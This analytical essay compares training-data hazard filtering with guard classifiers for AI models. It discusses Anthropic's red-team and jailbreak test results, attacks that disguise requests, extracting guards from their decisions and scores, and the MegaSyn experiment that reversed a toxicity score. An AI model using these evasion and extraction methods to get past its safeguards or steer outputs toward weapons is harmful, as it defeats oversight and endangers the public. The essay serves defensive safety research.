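The generator's ability to use material in its prompt can also serve legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use material, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, in databases that the model can consult only for trusted users. They did not build such a system, but it could use familiar components. A biosecurity researcher would sign in with a verified account and ask a question. The service would check which collections that account may use, search them and add the relevant passages to the prompt. The generator would then answer from those passages, and the guard would apply a looser rule for that subject and that user.

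Supplying hazardous material in context has advantages over training a second model on it. The developer can give a vaccine laboratory access to one collection but not the others, record which passages each user received, and withdraw access the same day. The generator's parameters don't change, so it doesn't retain the material after the session.

However, vetted users would get a weaker assistant than a model trained on the field. Even with the relevant passages in context, it would still perform slightly worse, and a specialist's question may draw on knowledge that nobody thought to put in the collection. A model trained on the field could also connect ideas from passages that a search would not retrieve together.

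The developer would also have to protect the knowledge base from theft. A useful one would contain the best of the discarded documents, sorted and searchable, which would make it a better target than the unsorted documents. But if ordinary users' agents can search the web freely, restricting access to the knowledge base protects only the material that a search engine would not find.

Circuit breaking is also an obstacle, because a generator that cannot process text about the subject cannot use the database. A closed service might solve this by keeping the adapters separate from the main model and switching them off for vetted accounts. O'Brien and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and it would make the account check a more attractive target.

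### Whether a good guard makes filtering redundant

In forum debates about filtering, critics have turned the open-book result into an argument against the whole two-layer design. They grant for the sake of argument that filtering works perfectly, with no hazardous knowledge left in the parameters and no loss of anything else. Then they reason as follows:

1. An agent can still reach the hazardous knowledge through search, tools and reasoning about what it finds.
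2. Preventing that takes either a guard or training that stops the model from using its tools in this way.
3. A guard or training method good enough for that job would also stop an unfiltered model from answering from memory.
4. So filtering adds nothing.

The first step is well supported. The second is also fair, because circuit breaking is training of this kind, and it was the only technique that stopped O'Brien and colleagues' models from using biothreat material supplied in context.

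The third step is the weak one. A guard can catch an agent using a hazardous document by recognizing the document, which may provide several pages of evidence. When an unfiltered model answers from memory, the guard has only a request that may be vague and an answer that may be short. A guard could be good at catching hazardous documents but mediocre at catching answers from memory. Filtering pushes attackers toward supplying documents, which is useful to the developer if documents are easier to catch. Nobody has shown that they are, and the example of the reordered procedure suggests that they won't always be.

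The argument also assumes that a guard is either good enough or not. O'Brien and colleagues reply that input classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to prevent all of them. If some attacks get through, the generator's own knowledge matters. The benefit of filtering the training data then depends on how many attackers supply their own documents, and no published figure reliably establishes that number.

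The redundancy argument assumes that the guard is always present. It therefore does not cover theft, because someone who copies the generator can run it without the guard. An unfiltered generator gives the thief the hazardous knowledge immediately, while a filtered one requires the thief to collect the right documents as well. The combined attack shows that someone who has those documents can get past both filtering and circuit breaking. Filtering still helps against thieves and buyers who lack the expertise to collect the documents.

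Filtering also matters in closed-book use, when the model has no documents to consult. Some services offer no search or uploads, and a developer can disable these features for new or suspicious accounts. Disabling them protects the public only if the model doesn't already know the answers. Filtering matters for the same reason when users ask a dangerous question on impulse and don't think to find a paper first. These users are probably less capable than the attackers who do, but there may be more of them.

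The critics' best reply is that models much stronger than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained might work out dangerous technologies from the chemistry and biology that the filter leaves in, with no document and no tools. Humans first did so from more basic science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and how this changes with scale. If they can, the closed-book case for filtering will weaken as models improve.

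## Red-team tests and production figures from closed services

The value of filtering depends partly on how often guards fail in practice. Most of the published measurements come from Anthropic, which has put several generations of guards around Claude models that it did not try to train without hazardous knowledge.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known figures for Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, come from tests of two different systems. People attacked a prototype that refused far too many requests for everyday use, while automated tests measured a later, more practical version.

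To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The central estimate of total testing time was 4,720 hours, based partly on participants' own reports. The often-quoted 3,000 hours is the low end of the estimated range.

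None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five. One report seemed at first to succeed completely, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens of text after the guard had flagged the answer.

The prototype was robust but impractical to deploy. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its guards were also as large as the generator, because the researchers had fine-tuned them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the guards protected.

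Many of the highest-scoring reports came from participants who exploited the grading by asking milder questions or drawing out long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected facts. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Tests of a guard around a filtered generator will have the same problem, since a long answer about ordinary chemistry can score points without helping anyone build a weapon.

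The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. An input classifier cut the figure to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from the input classifier, which acts before the generator runs, so the generator's knowledge matters only for the few attacks that get past it.

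The later system covered only chemical weapons. Its guards were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and protected a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers tested it on 5,681 software-generated attacks that used techniques missing from the guards' training data. Sonnet blocked 14% of these attacks on its own and over 95% with the guards. The guards raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the service. The 405 participants did not attack this version, so their 3,000 hours of testing are not evidence of how well it would resist human attackers.

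### A public challenge and the first deployment

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get past the guards on eight questions about chemical weapons. AI Safety Level 3 is the company's name for the protections it applies to models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. In the challenge, 339 participants got past the guards on the first question, and four of them got past them on all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average.

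In total, the successful answers to the eight questions contained about 69% as many of the key facts as answers from an unguarded, helpful-only model. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a more patient attacker could probably have extracted more.

Anthropic put guards of this kind around Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these guards initially covered only biological weapons, so the results on chemical weapons provide little direct evidence about them. Anthropic adds that the deployed guards were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false refusals, and that both differences could make them easier to defeat.

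In Anthropic's own tests before release, the guards blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attacks built from 25 biology questions it considered harmful. They also blocked every exchange from an internal trial on planning a biological attack. On WMDP, the wider test that includes WMDP-Bio, they blocked only 64.6%. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on WMDP because it covers proxy knowledge and leaves out the questions that worry the company most.

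That lower figure matters for the combined design because researchers judge hazard filters by how much they reduce WMDP-Bio scores, yet Anthropic's guards are designed to let through about a third of WMDP. A company that filtered its training data until the generator failed WMDP-Bio would remove answers that its own guard is meant to allow. Some of that loss may be acceptable, since a filter can't tell a student from an attacker, but the two layers have different targets.

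The safeguards report also gives the best evidence that a developer can repair a guard quickly. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier human testing by date, had a language model write variations on the attacks in the first half, and trained a new guard on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it into service could take days.

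Anthropic expected that, even with quick repairs, a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on up to 10–20% of days. The damage on those days depends on what the generator can produce, and an attacker who has been planning for months can wait for such a day. Anthropic argues that a day of access may not be enough, because its main threat involves dozens of questions over weeks or months, and that a jailbreak usually makes the answers worse. It concedes that its protection is weaker against anyone who needs only a little guidance. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data would help most with this remaining risk, unless the attacker also supplies the missing documents.

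### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

Further testing of the original design, which had separate input and output classifiers, exposed two kinds of attack. One scattered a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text. The other disguised the answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, therefore switched to an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the generator writes it.

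Running a good guard over everything twice takes a lot of compute, so a cascade splits the work between two stages. The first stage uses little compute, checks all traffic, and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a check by the second. In the first version of the cascade, both stages were language models, and about 10% of traffic reached the second.

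The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the generator's activations. Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an answer that is still unfinished. Two answers can open with the same harmless sentence and only one of them turn dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the errors at each token t in proportion to

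exp(z̄ₜ / τ),

where z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. The harmless opening of a dangerous answer has a low score and so gets almost no weight, which leaves the probe free to call it harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a great deal of weight, as it should, because in service a single alarm can cut the answer off. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents one odd word from triggering it.

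When the probe's score passes a threshold, a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the service combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard).

Anthropic tested this system in December 2025 with a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live Claude Sonnet 4.5 service on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

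The next table compares the four systems in the 2026 paper. A high-risk find is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Cost is relative to the original design.

| System | Guard | Generator | High-risk finds | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 for input, a smaller model for output | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
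| Exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-model cascade | A model a third of the size, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe cascade | A probe, then the probe with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is the most convincing improvement. The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but the older figure came from a guard for a different subject, and the newer implementation of the same two-classifier design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it.

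The counts of high-risk finds are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 finds on average. If finds are independent, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. A single find in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing therefore cannot establish that the probe cascade is the most robust of the four, though it may well be.

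No participant in the bounty programme answered all eight questions through the two-model cascade, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper does not report whether such testers found any for the probe cascade. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organization FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper only thanks them and does not break down their findings. Nearly all the published figures are therefore Anthropic's own, including those from outside participants, whom Anthropic recruited, paid and graded.

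Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much an attack damages the generator's answers. They applied two attacks of the kinds described above to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the attacks left about 49% and 15% of the model's advantage over chance. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters left 50% to 58% of the advantage on hazardous questions.

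A disguise that gets past the guard can thus remove as much of the generator's advantage as hazard filtering does. If the two losses multiplied, a generator with 58% of its advantage left would keep about 28% under the milder attack. Nobody has tested whether they do. The losses might overlap if filtering and disguise both mainly eliminate the hardest answers, or compound if a model with shaky knowledge performs badly on disguised requests.

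### How capable the guard had to be

Anthropic moved from guards as large as the generator to much smaller ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 protected Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model, and did at least as well as the guards around Claude Sonnet 3.7 had in earlier tests. A guard can therefore have the necessary subject knowledge without matching the generator's general ability, at least for a chatbot that answers preset questions.

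Sharma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned guards from models of five sizes on the same data and found that larger guards caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. But targeted training can matter more than size, since the guards fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed a larger model that was given written instructions instead.

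Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier probe than the cascade's, on Claude Sonnet 4, with about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, less often than against the small first-stage model and only slightly more often than against the Claude Haiku 4.5 guard. The probe and the guard made different mistakes, so together they did much better than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for this combination using the same data on which they reported the result, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights did nearly as well.

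In the final system, more than half the weight in the combined score comes from a probe on a large model with broad knowledge. The separate guard can be small partly because the generator already does much of the processing needed to interpret the exchange. A filtered generator would do less of it. Rathi and Radford's probes on filtered models could detect medicine but struggled to separate its branches, and even on an unfiltered Claude, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless science than the separate guards did. Filtering the generator could therefore make guarding harder in one respect, by weakening the probe, which is the component that needs the least compute.

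A developer who gave up the probe would probably pay only a few per cent more to run the service. If the original design added about 23.7% to the running cost, as the 2025 system did, the two-model cascade would add about 7% and the probe cascade about 1%. These figures are rough because the generators differ.

A developer might instead give the probe an easier task. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's system starts with a fast classifier that decides only whether an exchange is about biology, and passes those that are to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts at misuse. A probe on a filtered generator can probably recognize biology but not attempts at misuse, so hazard filtering fits OpenAI's design better. More traffic would reach the second stage, though, because the first would also pass on harmless questions about biology, which are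 the majority.

All these generators were trained on hazardous material, so the tests can't show how much smaller the guard could be around a generator trained without it. That reduction in size is the intended benefit of the two-layer design.

### Why Anthropic preferred guards to filtering

Jerry Wei, who helped lead the work on both generations of guards, has explained on X why Anthropic decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He grants its main advantage, which is that if a model knew nothing about a dangerous subject, neither a jailbreak nor the theft of its weights would matter much.

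Wei objects that the company could not get this benefit without unacceptable drawbacks. Removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects on the model's abilities in those fields, and he expects the effects to shrink further as models do their own research with tools. Anthropic also tried filtering that kind of data, but this did not give it enough assurance. Broader filtering had mixed results. He says more research might have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Guards are easier to update and to adapt to new threats. He allows that filtering could suit subjects with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

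Wei's account fits the one filtering result that Anthropic has published in detail. Chen and colleagues' filter left the model with about two thirds of its above-chance score on hazardous questions. But they presented this as a success, which fits Wei's account less well, and Wei gives no numbers that would explain the change of view.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it too thin to settle anything. His questions were about details that can decide whether filtering works:

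- How much did dangerous abilities fall, compared with neighbouring knowledge that has legitimate uses?
- Did Anthropic use a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages?
- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or try to restore lost knowledge afterwards by training on safe text?
- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or did experts design longer tasks with tools?
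- Did the company run all these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

O'Brien's question about replacement documents comes from his own project, where replacing the removed text with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A company that simply deleted documents could conclude that filtering ruins a model for science, when a better mixture of data would have avoided much of the loss. However, O'Brien works with much smaller models, and he agrees that simple filtering will struggle to make precise cuts. He hopes to see a study of how filtering's effects change with model size.

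The two also judge filtering by different standards. Wei asks whether filtering alone could make a model safe enough, even when the model has tools. That test is very demanding, and the guards wouldn't pass an equivalent one, since Anthropic expects them to fail on some days. For a service that already has guards, it is more useful to ask how much filtering reduces the harm when they fail. If the two-thirds figure from Chen and colleagues held for real answers, filtering would remove about a third of the harm from each guard failure in closed-book use, with little measured loss of harmless abilities.

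A third is a modest gain, and an attacker with the right documents could undo most of it. Wei's preference for guards is reasonable if a company can afford only one of the two. His argument is a weaker reason to leave out a narrow filter, because most of the drawbacks he describes come from broad filtering.

### Whether Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4

A commenter in the forum discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already combined data filtering with guard classifiers. The commenter said the company filtered some weapons-related text from Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for its stricter protections, but the model did not end up clearly below it. If so, Claude Opus 4 would be the first known commercial model with both layers.

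Anthropic's documents don't settle whether it filtered hazardous material from the training data. In the system card, its published account of the model and its safety tests, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in training, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean screening for weapons material, or for spam and poor writing. Anthropic uses almost the same words about Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much later model. Neither the company's list of deployment measures for Claude Opus 4 nor its summary of layered defences mentions hazard filtering. Chen and colleagues say only that they experimented with it.

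The test results are no more decisive. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 had improved at biology and at using tools but had "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge". A partial filter would produce roughly this pattern, but ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge could too. On 33 questions about biological weapons, the model beat experts on 17, against 18 for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A difference of one question is well within chance, and Anthropic says human graders scored this test unreliably. The company also gave its models search tools during its tests of knowledge, which would have hidden much of a filter's effect.

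In support of hazard filtering, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model that only looks up documents adds little to what a person could find with the same tools. In an experiment in the card relevant to this argument, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed and a research tool switched on, scored 63%, and those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Every plan contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail.

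A model can therefore help people well beyond what they find on their own in two days online. The trial doesn't show whether the help came from facts stored in the model or from its skill at finding, reading and organizing documents. Filtering could remove the first kind of help but very little of the second. Repeating the trial with a filtered model as capable as Claude Opus 4 would separate the two, and a developer would learn more about the value of filtering from that than from another multiple-choice score.

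### One model with exemptions, or two models

Guards and filters both hinder legitimate specialists, so Anthropic exempts some organizations from particular guards. An applicant must already have a relationship with the company, pass a legitimacy check, show basic security and have a clean record under the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempted users and can switch the guards back on. An exemption requires only a change of settings because everyone uses the same generator.

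O'Brien proposes two models that share most of their training. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version would serve more than 99% of users and know perhaps enough biology for the first year of a doctorate. The other would continue pretraining on the removed text and other sensitive material, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it. The proposal assumes that few people need the sensitive knowledge and that most of the danger comes from the general public.

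A universal jailbreak of Anthropic's service gives access to the same knowledgeable model that vetted users get, while in O'Brien's arrangement it gives access only to the filtered model. The same difference applies when a guard fails. Anthropic considers it worse for its output classifiers to be down while the service answers harmful questions than for a universal jailbreak to be public. Such a failure would be far less serious if the general model lacked hazardous knowledge.

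Stolen credentials are equally dangerous with one model or two, because someone who takes over a vetted laboratory's account gets an unguarded, knowledgeable model in either case. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys from exempted organizations. The risk of stolen weights is a stronger argument for two models. The knowledgeable one would serve under 1% of users, so the company could keep it on fewer machines with tighter controls, and the model on most of its servers would be worth less to a thief.

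However, the company would have to train, test and maintain a second model in every generation. The specialist branch might also be worse at its subject than a model trained on it from the start, as Shilov and colleagues' doubts about late training suggest. Anthropic's exemption avoids both problems because it gives vetted users the company's best model.

In both arrangements, vetting favours people already at established institutions. A student or independent researcher who can't pass it is occasionally refused wrongly under Anthropic's arrangement, and gets a model that doesn't know the subject under O'Brien's. The missing knowledge may be harder to notice than a refusal, because a filtered model can answer fluently and be wrong.

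## Extraction studies: what a guard reveals and how it is protected

If the guard's weights contain the hazardous knowledge that filtering kept out of the generator, that knowledge is still in the system, in a smaller file. The resulting risk depends on the kind of guard and how much of it an outsider can observe.

### What different kinds of guard contain

A keyword list contains the least information that a thief could misuse. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, for example, consists of terms picked from papers related to biological threats. Someone who stole it would learn which subjects worry the developer and could use the terms to search for documents, but would find no instructions. A developer can also hash the terms to make them hard to read.

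A small encoder, such as the ModernBERT-Large model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned, converts a passage into a list of numbers and then into a score. It has no built-in way to write an answer, but developers usually pretrain encoders to guess hidden words in ordinary text, so it stores some facts about which words belong together. A thief could probably use it to fill gaps in a document but for little else.

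A guard fine-tuned from a language model may hold more hazardous knowledge from pretraining than from its own training set. The guards that Sharma and colleagues built began as general-purpose Claude models, and such a guard probably keeps most of the chemistry it learned in pretraining.

The input classifier also keeps the parts needed to generate text. Its prompt describes the task, includes the conversation and stops just before the verdict, which the guard gives by predicting the next word. Sharma and colleagues compared this with adding a value head, a new layer that outputs a number. Predicting the next word, the design closer to an ordinary text generator, was more accurate for both input and output classifiers, perhaps because it makes fuller use of what the model learned in pretraining. They still chose a value head for the output classifier because it made checking an unfinished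 answer simpler.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, train a guard to model the text it judges. They start from an 8-billion-parameter model that writes by filling in hidden words. The guard hides parts of a prompt or answer and estimates how well it could restore them if the text were labelled "unsafe" and if it were labelled "safe". Its score is

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

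and it flags the text when s is above zero. One term in its training loss rewards the guard for restoring each text under its correct label. For a harmful example, that means practising harmful text under the label "unsafe".

Lek and colleagues had a good reason to train their guard to reconstruct text. A guard trained only to give verdicts can rely on shortcuts, such as reacting to the phrase "credit card details" whatever the rest of the prompt says. When they asked their own model for a direct verdict instead of comparing the two labels, its average score for ranking unsafe text above safe text fell from 0.916 to 0.889. This suggests that a guard may judge text better if it also learns to produce it, although the comparison somewhat favours their method because they trained the model for reconstruction. Their tests covered general harms such as violence and hate speech, so the result may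 not hold for weapons science.

The table compares the options. Its last column is inferred because no published test appears to measure how much hazardous science a guard can write.

| Guard | What a thief gets | Likely ability to write hazardous text |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Names of sensitive subjects | None |
| Small encoder | A detector for those subjects | Filling in missing words |
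| Language model trained to give verdicts | A detector and much of the model's earlier knowledge | Considerable after some further training |
| Language model trained to reconstruct text | A detector, earlier knowledge and practice on harmful examples | Possibly some without further training |

### The loss function of Anthropic's output classifier

The published training loss for Sharma and colleagues' output classifier also includes a reward for producing text:

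L = λ · L_NTP(t₁, …, t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k)), summed over k from 1 to T.

The tokens of an answer are t₁ to t_T, and y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The sum on the right trains the guard's running estimate, p, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The penalty at each token, called binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, the penalty at a given token is about 0.11 if p is 0.9 and about 0.69 if p is 0.5.

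The term on the left is the standard pretraining loss, which penalizes the guard for assigning a low probability to each token that actually comes next, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Sharma and colleagues describe the term as regularization, which generally means an addition to the loss that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

The formula applies this term to the answers the guard is learning to label, including the harmful ones. Training therefore rewards the guard for predicting, token by token, the dangerous answers that a helpful-only model wrote. The finished guard may be able to write similar answers, but nobody appears to have tested this inference from the formula.

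The size of the effect would depend on λ. If λ is very small, the term may teach the guard little that is new. Even with λ set to zero, the guard would keep its knowledge from pretraining unless the classification training happened to overwrite it.

A developer might keep much of the benefit by applying the next-token term only to harmless answers. It could also use Wang and colleagues' method of withholding the reward on risky tokens. To test whether this helps, researchers could train guards with several values of λ and compare how well each guard and its starting model complete closed-book statements about the hazard. That would take far less compute than training another generator.

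In normal use the output classifier returns only a number, so users cannot make it produce text. Someone who stole the weights would not face that restriction. Guards that reply in words lack this protection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that two of ten public guard models sometimes produced harmful content instead of blocking it.

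### What block-or-pass decisions reveal

An ordinary user learns only whether the guard let an exchange through, but that can be enough to copy a simple classifier. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, one of the first practical studies of model extraction, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used only the labels that classifiers returned to build copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. The originals were small models trained on data such as tables of personal or financial information and images of digits.

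A guard is much harder to extract when it reads free text and has billions of parameters. An outsider would have to collect the guard's decisions on many texts and train a substitute on them. *PRADA* (2018) notes that earlier extraction attacks had assumed the attacker lacked a large set of natural examples. For a hazard guard, the most useful examples would be hazardous documents, and someone who already has thousands of those has little need for the knowledge contained in the guard.

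A copy of the guard would be more useful for evasion. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone who has copied a spam or malware detector can often work out how to avoid it. An attacker could practise on the copy without sending blocked requests to the real service, which would then lose one of its main ways of detecting attackers.

Each decision leaks at most one bit of the guard's knowledge, so 10,000 decisions leak at most 10,000 bits, about the size of 200 words of plain text. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter guard, stored at 16 bits each, take up 128 billion bits, so nobody could reconstruct more than a tiny part of such a guard from its decisions alone.

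A few bits can still be valuable to someone who knows what to ask. Suppose a person is unsure which of four values belongs in a procedure. Three decisions are enough to identify the right value if the guard blocks only correct procedures, but its decisions don't help if it blocks everything on the subject. A guard precise enough to let through an ignorant generator's harmless mistakes in fine details, which seemed desirable earlier in the design, would therefore also reveal which details are correct. Blocking by topic avoids this leak but refuses more legitimate questions.

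A guard that checks an answer as the generator writes it reveals slightly more, because the user can see where the answer stopped, which may hint at what triggered the guard. Sharma and colleagues tested whether their classifiers stopped answers early enough. Out of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. When the researchers cut those answers off where the output classifier would have stopped them, only 117 were still harmful.

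### What numerical scores reveal

A model is far easier to copy if it returns confidence scores with its answers. Tramèr and colleagues trained models through their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, then copied them using between 650 and 4,013 queries each. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The fastest attack took 70 seconds and the slowest about 35 minutes. For some types of model, attacks without scores needed up to 100 times as many queries.

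Logistic regression, the type of model behind linear probes, shows why scores help so much. With d weights w and a constant b, the score f(x) for an input x satisfies

log(f(x) / (1 − f(x))) = w · x + b.

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. A label alone shows only whether w · x + b is above or below a threshold.

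This result is directly relevant to the probes in Anthropic's newer guards. Outsiders can't set up the equations for a closed model because they never see the activations that the probe takes as input. If the developer published the generator's weights but kept the probe private, outsiders could calculate the activations themselves. A service that reported the probe's scores would then expose the probe to much the same attack.

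The equations do not work on a guard made from a large language model, but the guard's scores would still help someone train a substitute and see which words matter. Lek and colleagues use their guard's scores to find the words that make a prompt look unsafe. This could help a company explain a mistaken refusal to a customer, but it could also help an attacker reword a prompt.

Model inversion, which recovers information about a model's training data, is the more worrying possibility for a guard trained on dangerous answers. Tramèr and colleagues describe extraction as a possible first step towards inversion, since many inversion attacks work better with full access to a model. When they copied kernel logistic regression models, they recovered significant information about individual training examples, because these models store some of their training examples.

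The result applies only weakly to a language model, which doesn't keep its examples in such a readable form. It applies more directly to a guard that compares each request with a stored collection of hazardous passages. That collection is itself the hazardous knowledge, so the developer should protect it as such.

### What gradients and weights reveal

Someone who has the weights can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the score. More importantly, they can run the model in ways its makers did not intend. Lek and colleagues give a harmless example using their own guard. They find the riskiest words in an unsafe prompt, hide them, and have the guard fill the gaps under the label "safe". A separate guard model then judges whether the new prompt is safe.

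With the largest number of edits allowed, this succeeded for 60.7% of prompts on average, ranging from 17% on one test set to 99% on another. One prompt about the best ways to bring about the end of the world became a question about the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. The safe version was grammatical but no longer about the original subject.

In principle, someone could reverse the labels and have the guard rewrite safe text as unsafe, but Lek and colleagues demonstrate only rewriting unsafe text as safe. Replacing a few words is much easier than writing an accurate procedure, so the experiment is weak evidence that a guard could write one.

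Someone who stole the guard's weights wouldn't need such a technique. A guard made from a language model is still a language model, so the thief could train it to answer questions, as developers train any chatbot. This is the clearest way for hazardous knowledge to leak from a guard. The risk depends more on what the original model knew than on how the guard was trained.

### The drug-discovery generator that sought toxicity

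A guard can also be dangerous without writing anything, because its score can steer a generator. Let x be a possible output and let y = 1 mean that the output is hazardous. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y = 1) ∝ p(x) × p(y = 1 | x).

The generator supplies p(x), the probability that it would produce x, and the classifier supplies p(y = 1 | x), the probability that x is hazardous. Multiplying p(x) by 1 − p(y = 1 | x) favours harmless outputs, while multiplying it by p(y = 1 | x) favours hazardous ones. The basic risk in classifier-guided generation is therefore that any score that can steer the generator away from harm can also steer it towards harm.

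A small drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed how easily this can happen in chemistry. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins reproduces the account he published in 2022 with Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and other models score them. It normally favours molecules predicted to act on a disease and penalizes those predicted to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it and directed the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

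In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's set range. They included VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The team had not expected this, because the training data did not include these nerve agents. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the work took only some programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. Urbina and Ekins stopped there without narrowing down the list by computer, and nobody synthesized or tested any of the molecules.

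The figure of 40,000 is limited evidence of toxicity, because the team used the toxicity model's scores both to search for molecules and to count them, so an error in the model would affect both. The appearance of known weapons is better evidence, because chemists established their toxicity independently. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* draws the same distinction, concluding that the work showed how easy the redirection was, but not that the new molecules were toxic.

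Some experts doubt that the result brings anyone much closer to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough chemical agents. These objections concern how dangerous the molecules were and don't challenge the finding that a safety score can be reversed.

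The case resembles the two-model design. The generator's training set consisted mainly of drug-like molecules and left out the nerve agents, but the score still guided it to them. A developer who filters a language model's training data and trains a guard with hazardous knowledge might therefore worry that someone who stole both models could combine them to undo the filtering.

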